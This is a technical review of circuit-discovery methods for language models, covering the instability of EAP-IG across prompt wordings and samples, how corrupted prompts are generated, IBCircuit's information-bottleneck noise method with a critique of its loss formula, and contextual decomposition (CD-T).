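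### Different wordings of one task

The choice of clean prompts matters too. EAP-IG averages each edge's score over the whole dataset, which makes sense if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. In entity binding, it reads which object is in each box, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and must then name the object in one of the boxes.

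The variants of a task differ in complexity, syntax or vocabulary. An IOI prompt might have three people instead of two, use the passive voice, or call the people "Person X" and "Person Y". Each task has its own rule for corrupting prompts. In entity binding, for example, the corrupted prompt asks about a box that is not in the list.

Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts per variant and kept the top 5 per cent of edges. They then tested each circuit on held-out prompts from other variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of that of the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Over three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), this gave 136 pairs of variants:

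| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In one set of entity-binding prompts, every prompt lists eight boxes, and only the position of the box being asked about varies. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

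One-way transfer is harder to interpret. It may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. This seems to be true of ESM-3, where the circuit for differing copies also works on identical copies, but the circuit for identical copies does not fully work on differing ones. But one-way transfer could also come from two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

The overlap between two circuits is a weak indicator of whether one will work on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

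A circuit can have this problem and still score high on faithfulness. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers, EAP-IG found a single circuit in Llama with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding but only 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 70 per cent were in just one of them and 2 per cent were in neither, so the mixed circuit was mostly two circuits put together.

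Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging and running an existing method on each group. Their grouping method, DCD-Cluster, records which edges account for 99 per cent of each prompt's total attribution and clusters prompts with similar sets of edges. It separated different tasks completely and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs without transfer. However, the circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, even though the researchers had set the number of groups to match the number of variants. As they suggest, the groups are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test.

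Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper division. They identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from many sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups.

The position of the changed word may explain part of this split. In a template such as "The keys from the cabinets", the corrupted prompt changes the first noun, and the model has to carry that noun's number forward to the end of the prompt. In "The keys that the cabinet", the corrupted prompt changes the last word, which is already where the model predicts the verb. A new template can therefore change where the two prompts differ, as well as their wording.

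Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since nobody can test every possible template. Rai and colleagues' results support this conclusion for IOI and entity binding but much less for sequence completion, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

### Different samples of the same prompts

Even if the wording stays the same, the circuit can depend on which prompts are in the dataset. Méloux and colleagues measured this with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling prompts with replacement so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and, in the last column, the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output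 differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases | Circuit error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
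| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |

The average is 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under the bootstrap, and only one of the eight rows reaches it.

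These numbers probably understate how stable paired circuits can be. Many of the Llama circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour, so it is not surprising that they varied. The circuits could also be tiny, with between 3 and 12 edges for IOI in a comparison of several settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have a Jaccard index of 0.4, so replacing a few borderline edges is enough to produce a low score.

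On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap but 0.15 on new prompts. This gap is also odd, because resampling old prompts should not change a circuit much more than replacing them all. The two experiments therefore seem to have differed in some way besides the resampling.

Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between templates. This apparent contradiction may arise because Méloux and colleagues averaged over a dataset before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues compared the circuits of individual prompts. Averaging can combine several circuits into one that looks stable, as it did with the mixed tasks.

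Part of the variation comes from the model and part from the approximation. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge on every prompt and compared the measured effects with EAP's estimates. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean with real patching, but often larger than the mean with EAP. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still varies by about 10 per cent from one sample to the next. This variation can move an edge near the cutoff in or out of the circuit, but it doesn't affect whether an edge with a very high score is included.

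Wu and colleagues reduce the noise by changing how EAP-IG uses its gradients. As the blend moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt, EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves in some steps and jumps in others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

CEAP score = Σ ∇M(step k) · (activation at step k+1 − activation at step k)

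If x goes from 0 to 3 in the earlier metric min(x, 2), and reaches 2 in the first quarter of the blend, the slope is 1 for that quarter and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG therefore gives 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, while CEAP gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, which is the true effect of patching. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges in the same order as patching whenever the metric is a sum of separate contributions, one from each edge, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

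CEAP's stability was tested by comparing the circuits it found on four subsets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 for each task. The tests covered subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. CEAP removes some of the noise in the estimates, but it can't remove real differences in how the model handles different prompts.

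Larger units also give more stable results. When Pomerants and colleagues repeated their search on five random samples, 149 of the 180 heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five. For individual neurons, the figure was only 3,394 of 9,461.

Circuits found from a single prompt are the least stable. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG circuits of 1,000 edges recovered on average less than half of the model's performance when they came from one prompt, compared with about 65 per cent when they came from the whole dataset. To improve on this, they run EAP-IG separately on the prompt and nine others with the same structure or meaning, and keep the circuit that works best on the original prompt. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered about 60 per cent of the behaviour of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 1.3 per cent of its edges. The best of ten random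 circuits of that size did far worse, so the result is not only due to picking the best of ten.

### Generating corrupted prompts

Writing matched prompts by hand takes a long time, so the library of Seth and colleagues can generate them from clean data. An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one city with another. A token swap replaces a content word with a different single-token word of the same part of speech, which suits tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. A role swap reverses who does what to whom, for example by turning "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat chased the dog".

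All three are meant to change the correct answer. The library can also paraphrase a prompt or insert an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer. Such a prompt can't serve as the corrupted half of a pair, which has to change the answer. EAP will still produce scores, because the different words change many activations, but the scores reflect the rewording. Faithfulness also becomes unreliable, because it divides by the difference in the model's performance on the two prompts, which is now close to zero. The library warns the user about such pairs or rejects them.

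Paraphrases are useful for testing a circuit that has already been found. If the circuit works on "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it should also work on a reworded version with the same answer. Seth and colleagues divide the circuit's score on the reworded version by its score on the original, and a ratio near 1 indicates a robust circuit. A low ratio doesn't prove that the original circuit was wrong, since the model may use a different circuit for the new wording. Wu and Barez also use paraphrases to find circuits, adding them as extra clean prompts that each need their own corrupted version.

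Automatic generation of corrupted prompts can fail in several ways. The new prompt may have a different number of tokens from the original, so the two can't be compared position by position. The library discards such pairs by default, which may shrink a dataset with varied names considerably. A swap can also leave the answer unchanged, as when "school" replaces "store" in an IOI prompt or "great" replaces "good" in a review. Or it can change the answer to one the dataset doesn't supply, which leaves no wrong answer to use in the logit difference.

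The library therefore checks a dataset before circuit discovery begins. Among other things, it tests whether the two prompts in each pair have the same length, whether the answer is a single token, whether the model usually gets the clean prompts right and whether the logit difference gives a usable signal. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red. These checks can't determine whether a corruption isolates the computation the researcher wants to study. For example, prompts corrupted by relabelling the options could pass every check in a study of factual recall.

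A well-formed pair can also have too little effect on the model. On one multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The difference was −0.04 with the question stem and −0.16 without it. A circuit that scored 0.10 therefore had a faithfulness of about 2.2, even though the three numbers are close together. On another question, the model did better without the stem (0.39) than with it (0.17).

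Wu and Barez propose an alternative measure that treats deviations above and below the full model's score alike and stays between 0 and 1. But it still divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so a small deviation can reduce the measure to 0 when the gap is small. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in subject–verb agreement. The prompts with the worst faithfulness tended to be those with almost equal clean and corrupted scores, and the circuits' absolute errors on them were usually small.

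Some behaviours have no obvious corrupted version. Seth and colleagues give the example of following instructions, and their library offers its instruction-following dataset only for evaluation. They direct users who have clean prompts but no suitable corrupted counterparts to IBCircuit or CD-T.

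## IBCircuit: replacing components with noise fitted to clean prompts

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces components' activations with random noise, so it doesn't need corrupted prompts. The noise is fitted to have the same mean and variance as the model's activations on a batch of clean prompts. An optimiser then learns how much noise each component can take before the model's output changes, and the components that can take the least form the circuit. The method therefore compares a component's activation on one clean prompt with its typical activations on the others.

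### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing data that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. Suppose we want to replace an input X with a shorter summary Z that still predicts a target Y. The principle chooses the Z that minimises

−I(Y; Z) + β I(X; Z)

Here I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between Y and Z, which measures how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. If Y is equally likely to be "Mary" or "John" and Z always reveals which, their mutual information is one bit. It is zero if Z is unrelated to Y, or if Z never varies, since knowing a constant doesn't reduce our uncertainty about Y. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the target, and the second penalizes the information it keeps about the input, with weight β. For an IOI prompt, a good summary would keep the two names and which of them repeats, and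 drop the store and the flowers.

In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) used the bottleneck to find out which parts of an image a trained classifier relies on. They kept the classifier's weights fixed, added noise to the activations of one layer, and learned for each image how much noise every location could take without losing the correct class. In a photograph of monkeys, the classifier needed up to 3 bits per pixel from the faces but almost none from a tree. However, they point out that the classifier might still use information from a region like the tree when nobody adds noise. The same caution applies to heads with backups, such as the Name Movers in IOI.

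*Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2021) injects noise into graphs to find the part that best predicts a property of the whole. Bian and colleagues treat a transformer as a graph and follow one of that paper's proofs, with X as the whole model, Z as the circuit and Y as the model's output. They can't calculate either mutual information exactly for a language model, so they use a bound for each. The first term becomes the KL divergence between the output distributions of the full model and the model with noise. The second becomes a penalty that rises as a component receives less noise.

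### Mixing activations with noise

Each component has a weight λ between 0 and 1, which the paper calls an IB weight. During training, IBCircuit replaces the component's activation h with

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², both calculated from the component's activations over the batch. With λ = 1, the component works normally. With λ = 0, its output is pure noise, which has a typical size but contains no information about the particular prompt.

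The training loss has two parts:

Loss = KL divergence from the full model's output + α × penalty

The paper writes the penalty weight as β in its theory and α in its experiments. Gradient descent adjusts all the λs together while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss doesn't use correct or incorrect answers, so IBCircuit needs neither corrupted prompts nor answer labels. After training, the researcher chooses how many components to keep and keeps those with the largest λ.

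The method has two versions. The node version gives a λ to each attention head and leaves the MLPs intact, so GPT-2 small has only 144 weights to train. The edge version gives a λ to every connection from the embeddings, a head or an MLP to the input of a later MLP or the query, key or value input of a later head. Each of these inputs is the sum of its incoming edges, and each edge has its own mixture of signal and noise, so a head's output can reach one later component almost intact and another as noise.

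Bian and colleagues trained the node version for 1,300 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.05 and α = 1. They trained the edge version for 3,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, after 200 warm-up steps, and varied α between 0.01 and 1, using higher values when they wanted fewer edges. The implementation by Seth and colleagues runs for 1,000 epochs by default and trains the mask in a single batch, so its memory use grows with the size of the model.

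Schulz and colleagues learned a new mask for each image, but IBCircuit learns one λ per component for all prompts. IBCircuit can therefore combine two mechanisms into one circuit, as averaging EAP-IG scores over a dataset can.

### The penalty for one component

The penalty measures how far the mixture is from pure noise. On a prompt where the activation is h, the mixture has a normal distribution Q with mean λh + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Pure noise has a normal distribution P with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any two normal distributions, the KL divergence of Q from P is

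log(σ_P / σ_Q) + (σ_Q² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²) / (2σ_P²) − 1/2

The ratio of the standard deviations is 1/(1 − λ), so the first term becomes −log(1 − λ). The means differ by λ(h − μ). Substituting these gives

Penalty = −log(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

At λ = 0, all three terms are zero. As λ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, because the noise shrinks to zero and the mixture determines h exactly.

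A hypothetical head shows how the two parts of the loss conflict. Suppose it outputs +3 when the answer is the first name in the prompt and −3 when the answer is the second, and that each happens half the time. Its output h has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so h is always one standard deviation from the mean. Suppose also that later layers use only the sign of h.

| λ | Size of signal | Standard deviation of noise | Sign correct | Penalty |
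|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 84% | 0.443 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 99% | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | almost 100% | 2.213 |

Raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 more than doubles the penalty but corrects only about one sign in a hundred, so the optimiser is unlikely to raise λ that far unless α is small. If nothing in the later layers depended on this head, λ would fall to 0.

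The penalty does not itself favour useful components. Over the batch, (h − μ)² averages σ² by definition, so the average penalty simplifies to −log(1 − λ) − λ + λ², which depends only on λ. At the same λ, a head that carries the answer therefore has the same average penalty as a head that carries nothing useful, and only the KL divergence of the output can distinguish them.

Training all the weights together also affects how IBCircuit treats redundant heads. Suppose two heads carry the same ±3 signal and a later component adds their outputs. With λ = 0.9 for one head and 0 for the other, the penalty is 2.21 and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 3.0. With λ = 0.45 for both, the signal in the sum is just as strong, but the penalty falls to 0.70 and the standard deviation to 2.3. The optimiser should therefore share the signal between the heads, whereas ACDC would tend to keep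 only one.

Sharing has a drawback when the researcher chooses the circuit, because a component can be partly on during training but must be either included in the final circuit or left out. Two heads at 0.45 may both rank below a less important head that has no backup, and a small circuit would then lose their signal completely. Bian and colleagues do not test this case, and it is unclear how often it arises in a real model.

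### The aggregated formula

The penalty for one component is correct, but the formula that Bian and colleagues give for the whole model is not. They write the total as

−(log A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n)

where A = −Σ(1 − λᵢ) and B = Σ λᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. The main text defines n as the number of components, while the derivation in the appendix describes it as the number of data points in a batch.

This formula does not give a real number. Every λ is below 1, so every 1 − λ is positive and A is negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Dropping the minus sign would not fix it, because the derivation requires a sum of logarithms and the formula takes the logarithm of a sum.

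The squares have a similar problem. Adding the individual penalties gives Σ(1 − λᵢ)² and Σ λᵢ²(hᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ², but A² and B² are squares of sums, so deviations of opposite sign cancel in B. Suppose two heads both have λ = 0.9, and one is a standard deviation above its mean while the other is a standard deviation below. Then B is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while the correct sum of squares is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. The two heads retain as much information about the prompt as they would if their deviations had the same sign, but B² adds no penalty for it.

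*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and Park, 2023) presents a method for finding the part of a graph, such as a molecule, that determines the graph's class. It uses a related formula, −½ log A + A/(2n) + B²/(2n), where A = Σ(1 − λᵢ)². Because A is positive, the formula avoids taking the logarithm of a negative number. B is again a sum that is squared only after its terms are added, so deviations can still cancel.

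The formulas also differ in what they encourage. The table gives the batch-average penalty for 144 heads with the same λ and uncorrelated deviations. The third column uses the IBCircuit formula without the minus sign in A.

| λ of every head | Average of individual penalties | IBCircuit formula, sign removed | Formula of Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 71.96 | −1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 18.09 | −1.54 |
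| 0.9 | 2.21 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 2.61 |

Minimising the second or fourth column favours noise, as a bottleneck should. Minimising the third would instead keep nearly every head intact, because A² heavily penalises the noise itself. Strongly correlated deviations would weaken this effect, but the formula would still give pure noise a large penalty.

Bian and colleagues present the aggregated formula as part of their training objective, but their training code must have computed something else, because a loss with no real value cannot be used for training. When they raised α, the average λ fell, which is the opposite of what the third column would produce. Either the individual penalties or something like the formula of Seo and colleagues would fit this result, but the paper does not establish what they used. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the loss in their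 released code instead of copying the printed equation.

### What clean prompts have in common

Noise fitted to clean prompts removes what varies between them and preserves what they share, as an average over them does. If a component does the same thing on every clean prompt, replacing any amount of its output with this noise therefore won't change the model's output. The component's λ should fall towards 0, and it will look unnecessary even if the model cannot do the task without it.

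This is an inference from the method, and Bian and colleagues do not report it as a result. It also follows from the information bottleneck, because a component whose output never varies has no mutual information with the model's answer, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

For example, take the invented head from the first section, whose output h signals that a name has occurred twice, in a model with a logit difference of 1 + 0.5h. Suppose h averages 6 over clean IOI prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If IBCircuit replaces the head's output entirely with noise, the logit difference still averages 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Replacing the output with its mean over ABC prompts, where no name repeats, lowers the logit difference to 2.0. IBCircuit could therefore well drop a head that a paired method would keep.

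The head that outputs +3 or −3, by contrast, depends on the order of the names, which varies between clean prompts. Replacing its output with noise gives the wrong sign half the time and raises the KL divergence, so IBCircuit can find this head without using corrupted prompts.

Real heads probably lie between these two examples. A Duplicate Token Head that signalled only repetition would be hard for IBCircuit to detect. If its output also indicates which name was repeated, or where, that part varies between prompts and the noise destroys it. The variety of the batch matters for the same reason. If all the prompts share a single template and a fixed order of names, more of the model's computation is constant, so more of the mechanism could be missing from the circuit.

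One way to reveal a constant signal would be to fit the noise to a broader set of prompts, including some in which no name repeats. The added prompts would not have to match the clean prompts word for word. The KL divergence could still be computed on the clean IOI prompts alone, but the method would no longer be clean-only, because the reference distribution would include prompts without the behaviour.

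The argument also depends on whether IBCircuit calculates a separate mean and variance for each coordinate of a head's output vector. Schulz and colleagues estimated them separately for each feature in their network, but Bian and colleagues do not specify whether they do the same. If they used one mean and one variance for the whole vector, the noise would also scramble the vector's constant pattern, and IBCircuit would remove some of the same information as zero ablation.

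The noise may also exaggerate the importance of some components. Bian and colleagues criticise earlier patching methods for inserting activations that the model would not normally produce. Their own noise has a plausible size for each component, but it doesn't preserve the correlations between components. If two heads always indicate the same order of the names, replacing both with independent noise will make them indicate different orders half the time. This is a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing the ±3 head's output with a constant 0 would only remove information about the order of the names, whereas noise often indicates the wrong order. This misleading information may cause some of the KL divergence that keeps the head's λ high.

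### Tests on GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on IOI and greater-than, mostly in GPT-2 small. To score each circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from randomly selected corrupted prompts, not with noise. The corrupted prompts used other names for IOI and a start year ending in 01 for greater-than. IBCircuit therefore needs only clean prompts to find a circuit, but repeating these tests also requires corrupted ones.

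The evaluation drew replacement values from the corrupted prompts as a reference distribution, so it did not need matched pairs. It was also a fairly demanding test for IBCircuit, which uses noise to find components but was evaluated with values from corrupted prompts. ACDC and EAP, two of the methods in the comparison, normally use corrupted activations in the search as well.

The other competitors were attribution patching, which is the node version of EAP, and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the nodes.

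| Test | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the nodes of the manual circuit | IBCircuit did best | ACDC did better than IBCircuit |
| Behaviour of circuits made of heads | IBCircuit did best with few heads, but had a lower logit difference than the others above 90 | ACDC did better with few heads; about equal above 70 |
| Behaviour of circuits made of edges | IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP | IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP |

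For the first row, the researchers kept 10 to 100 per cent of the nodes, in steps of 10, and compared each selection with the manual circuit. The remaining rows are stronger evidence than the first, which measures agreement with the manual circuit.

On IOI, IBCircuit's circuits with more than 90 heads still had a logit difference of around 4. On their own set of IOI prompts, Conmy and colleagues measured 4.11 for the full model and 3.24 for the manual circuit, so a value near 4 is plausibly close to normal performance. But 90 heads is more than 60 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small, and the manual circuit has only 26. Results for circuits this large therefore give little evidence about whether IBCircuit has isolated a mechanism.

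Bian and colleagues treat a higher logit difference as better, even though a circuit without the Negative Name Movers can exceed the full model's score. KL divergence is a better measure because it increases when the circuit's output differs from the model's in either direction. IBCircuit's IOI result for circuits made of edges is the more convincing one because it had both a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than ACDC and EAP as the number of edges fell.

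These results are also some evidence against the worry about constant signals. Corrupted IOI prompts usually lack the repeated name, so a circuit without the heads that detect repetition should do badly when all activations outside it come from such prompts. IBCircuit's small circuits did well, so the signal from these heads apparently varies enough between clean prompts for noise to disrupt it, at least on this task. A more direct test would fit the noise once to clean prompts and once to ABC prompts, then compare the λs of the Duplicate Token Heads.

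IBCircuit did worse than ACDC on greater-than. Bian and colleagues suggest that this is because the task has no single correct answer, which might make the weights harder to learn. This explanation is not very persuasive, because the loss compares complete output distributions and so is well defined however many answers are valid. The edge version also did better than ACDC on the same task, keeping a probability difference above 50 per cent and a KL divergence below 0.15 even with very few edges.

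The difference between the node and edge versions may be more relevant. The manual greater-than circuit relies heavily on MLPs in the later layers. The node version cannot add noise to MLPs, so it has to find the important heads while all the MLPs keep processing whatever input they receive. The edge version can control what enters and leaves each MLP. The published experiments do not separate this explanation from others, such as the difference between noise and the year 01 as replacement values.

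Bian and colleagues also ran the edge version on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and, by their count, 2,235,025 edges. On IOI, the circuits IBCircuit found had a higher logit difference than EAP's when they contained between 30,000 and 70,000 edges, about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent of the total. IBCircuit seems to have performed about as well as EAP-IG, although the paper's summary has "EAP" where "EAP-IG" was probably intended. The experiment shows that millions of weights can be trained together, but it covers only one task, on which IBCircuit had already done well in the smaller model. Seth and colleagues later found IBCircuit less successful than the EAP methods at recovering IOI behaviour under patching.

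A circuit can also be scored without corrupted prompts. Seth and colleagues did this for an IBCircuit circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a task in which the model answers yes or no to harmful and harmless requests. The circuit gave the correct answer a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. But it kept 70 per cent of the neurons, so this was a weak test of whether the circuit is sufficient.

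### Testing the parts of the method

To test whether both parts of the loss are necessary, Bian and colleagues trained versions of IBCircuit with only one of them. On IOI, removing the penalty made the method slightly worse at recovering the manual circuit, while removing the KL divergence made it much worse. We would expect this from the average penalty for one component. If every component has the same penalty for a given λ, the penalty alone pushes all the weights towards 0 and provides no useful ranking.

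The small drop in performance from removing the penalty is more surprising. Without the penalty, the training loss doesn't reward noise, and setting every λ close to 1 would reproduce the full model's output almost perfectly. If the most important heads have the steepest gradients, their weights may rise fastest, so a ranking taken after a fixed number of epochs could still resemble the intended one. The result would then depend on the starting values and the length of training.

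With the complete loss, α directly controls the trade-off between a smaller circuit and one that reproduces the model more closely. After the same number of training steps, a larger α gave a lower average λ but a higher KL divergence. The right setting depends on which the user prefers.

Two further variants replaced parts of IBCircuit with parts of subnetwork probing, a mask-learning method that Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021. One used a hard-concrete mask, whose values can be exactly 0 or 1 but can still be trained by gradient descent. The other kept IBCircuit's mask but replaced the mutual-information penalty with one based on the probability that a mask value is nonzero. The researchers compared both variants with the original on the greater-than task, using circuits made of attention heads.

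The variant with the different penalty matched IBCircuit only in circuits of fewer than 20 heads and was clearly worse in larger ones, on both the probability difference and the KL divergence. The paper describes the result for the hard-concrete mask inconsistently. According to one sentence, that mask had the better probability difference except in circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, but the paper concludes that IBCircuit was better in the larger circuits. The conclusion fits the rest of the argument, in which the paper dismisses the small circuits because all the methods had a high KL divergence there.

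If the conclusion is right, the hard-concrete mask did better than IBCircuit on small circuits, which researchers most want to find. This may be because the hard-concrete mask can reach 0 or 1 during training, so the optimiser works with some components completely on or off, while IBCircuit's λs can all stay in between until the cutoff determines the final choice of components.

### Other learned masks

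*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also treats circuit discovery as an optimisation problem. It adapts pruning, which normally makes models smaller, to learn a mask over edges by gradient descent. Its motivation is similar to IBCircuit's. EAP scores each edge without considering which other edges will be in the circuit, whereas a learned mask can account for them because the gradient for one edge depends on the current state of all the others.

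Whether a mask-learning method needs corrupted prompts depends on what it replaces activations with. These methods all replace an activation h with λh + (1 − λ)r, where λ is the learned mask and r is the replacement value. If r is the activation on a matched corrupted prompt, the method needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. If r is zero or the mean over clean prompts, the method needs only clean prompts, but the mask inherits the weaknesses of zero or mean ablation. A clean mean has the same blind spot as IBCircuit's noise but avoids its random errors.

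The published comparisons do not show how much of IBCircuit's performance comes from the noise. ACDC and EAP differ from it in the search procedure as well as the replacement value, and the two variants based on subnetwork probing were designed to test the mask and the penalty. To isolate the effect of the replacement value r, an experiment would have to change only r, from Gaussian noise to a clean mean or a corrupted activation, and keep the same sigmoid mask, training schedule and measure of sparsity.

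## CD-T: splitting activations into relevant and background parts

CD-T (contextual decomposition for transformers) scores attention heads without replacing any activations. It splits a head's output into the head's average output and the deviation from that average, then calculates how much of the deviation reaches later components. The average takes the place of a replacement value, so whether CD-T needs corrupted prompts depends on which prompts are used to compute the average.

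### Contextual decomposition in LSTMs

Contextual decomposition began as a way to explain the predictions of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a state vector from each word to the next. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, wanted to measure how much a phrase contributes to a network's judgement of a whole review. They split the state after each word into two parts:

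State = β + γ

The relevant part, β, comes from the phrase alone. The rest, γ, includes anything that depends on both the phrase and the words around it. The network's last layer multiplies the final state by a weight matrix W, so Wβ is the phrase's contribution to each class's score.

One review in Murdoch and colleagues' data includes the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also compared each method's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and between 0.34 and 0.56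 for the other methods.

Some operations in the network mix β and γ, which makes them hard to separate. For example, LSTMs use multiplication in their gates. The product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) has four terms. Only β₁β₂ counts as relevant, and the other three, including both cross terms, go to γ.

Activation functions such as tanh also mix the parts, because f(β + γ) is not generally f(β) + f(γ). Murdoch and colleagues add the two parts in both possible orders and average the results:

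Relevant output = ½ [f(β) − f(0)] + ½ [f(β + γ) − f(γ)]

Suppose f(x) = min(x, 2), with β = 2 and γ = 1. Adding β first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding it after γ raises the output from 1 to 2. The average increase, 1.5, is β's share. The same calculation gives γ a share of 0.5, so the two shares sum to the true output of 2. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff between players, average over orders in the same way.

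The averaging rule does not use gradients, so it does not miss a contribution just because part of f is flat. In the earlier example where EAP gave an edge a score of 0, the activation fell from 3 to 0 and the metric fell from 2 to 0. With β = 3 and γ = 0, the rule gives the correct value of 2.

### Carrying a deviation through a transformer

In an LSTM, β starts as the embeddings of the chosen words. Hsu and colleagues start from a component inside the model instead. If a source head's output on the current prompt is a, and its mean output over a reference distribution is μ, then

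β = a − μ and γ = μ

The invented head from the first section outputs 6 on clean IOI prompts and 2 on average over ABC prompts. If CD-T uses the ABC mean as the head's background, the head starts with a relevant part β = 4 and a background part γ = 2. Everything the other components have added to the residual stream also counts as background. CD-T then carries both parts forward through each layer until they reach the target, which is either the logits or another head.

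A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight w and adds a constant, the bias b. The multiplication is easy to split, since w(β + γ) = wβ + wγ, but the bias belongs to neither part. CD-T divides it in proportion to their sizes, following a rule that Singh, Murdoch and Yu had introduced for other networks:

New β = wβ + b · |wβ| / (|wβ| + |wγ|)

New γ = wγ + b · |wγ| / (|wβ| + |wγ|)

With β = 2, γ = 1, w = 1 and b = 3, the relevant part receives two thirds of the bias and becomes 4, and the background part becomes 2. They sum to 6, the layer's true output, and the ratio between them is still 2 to 1.

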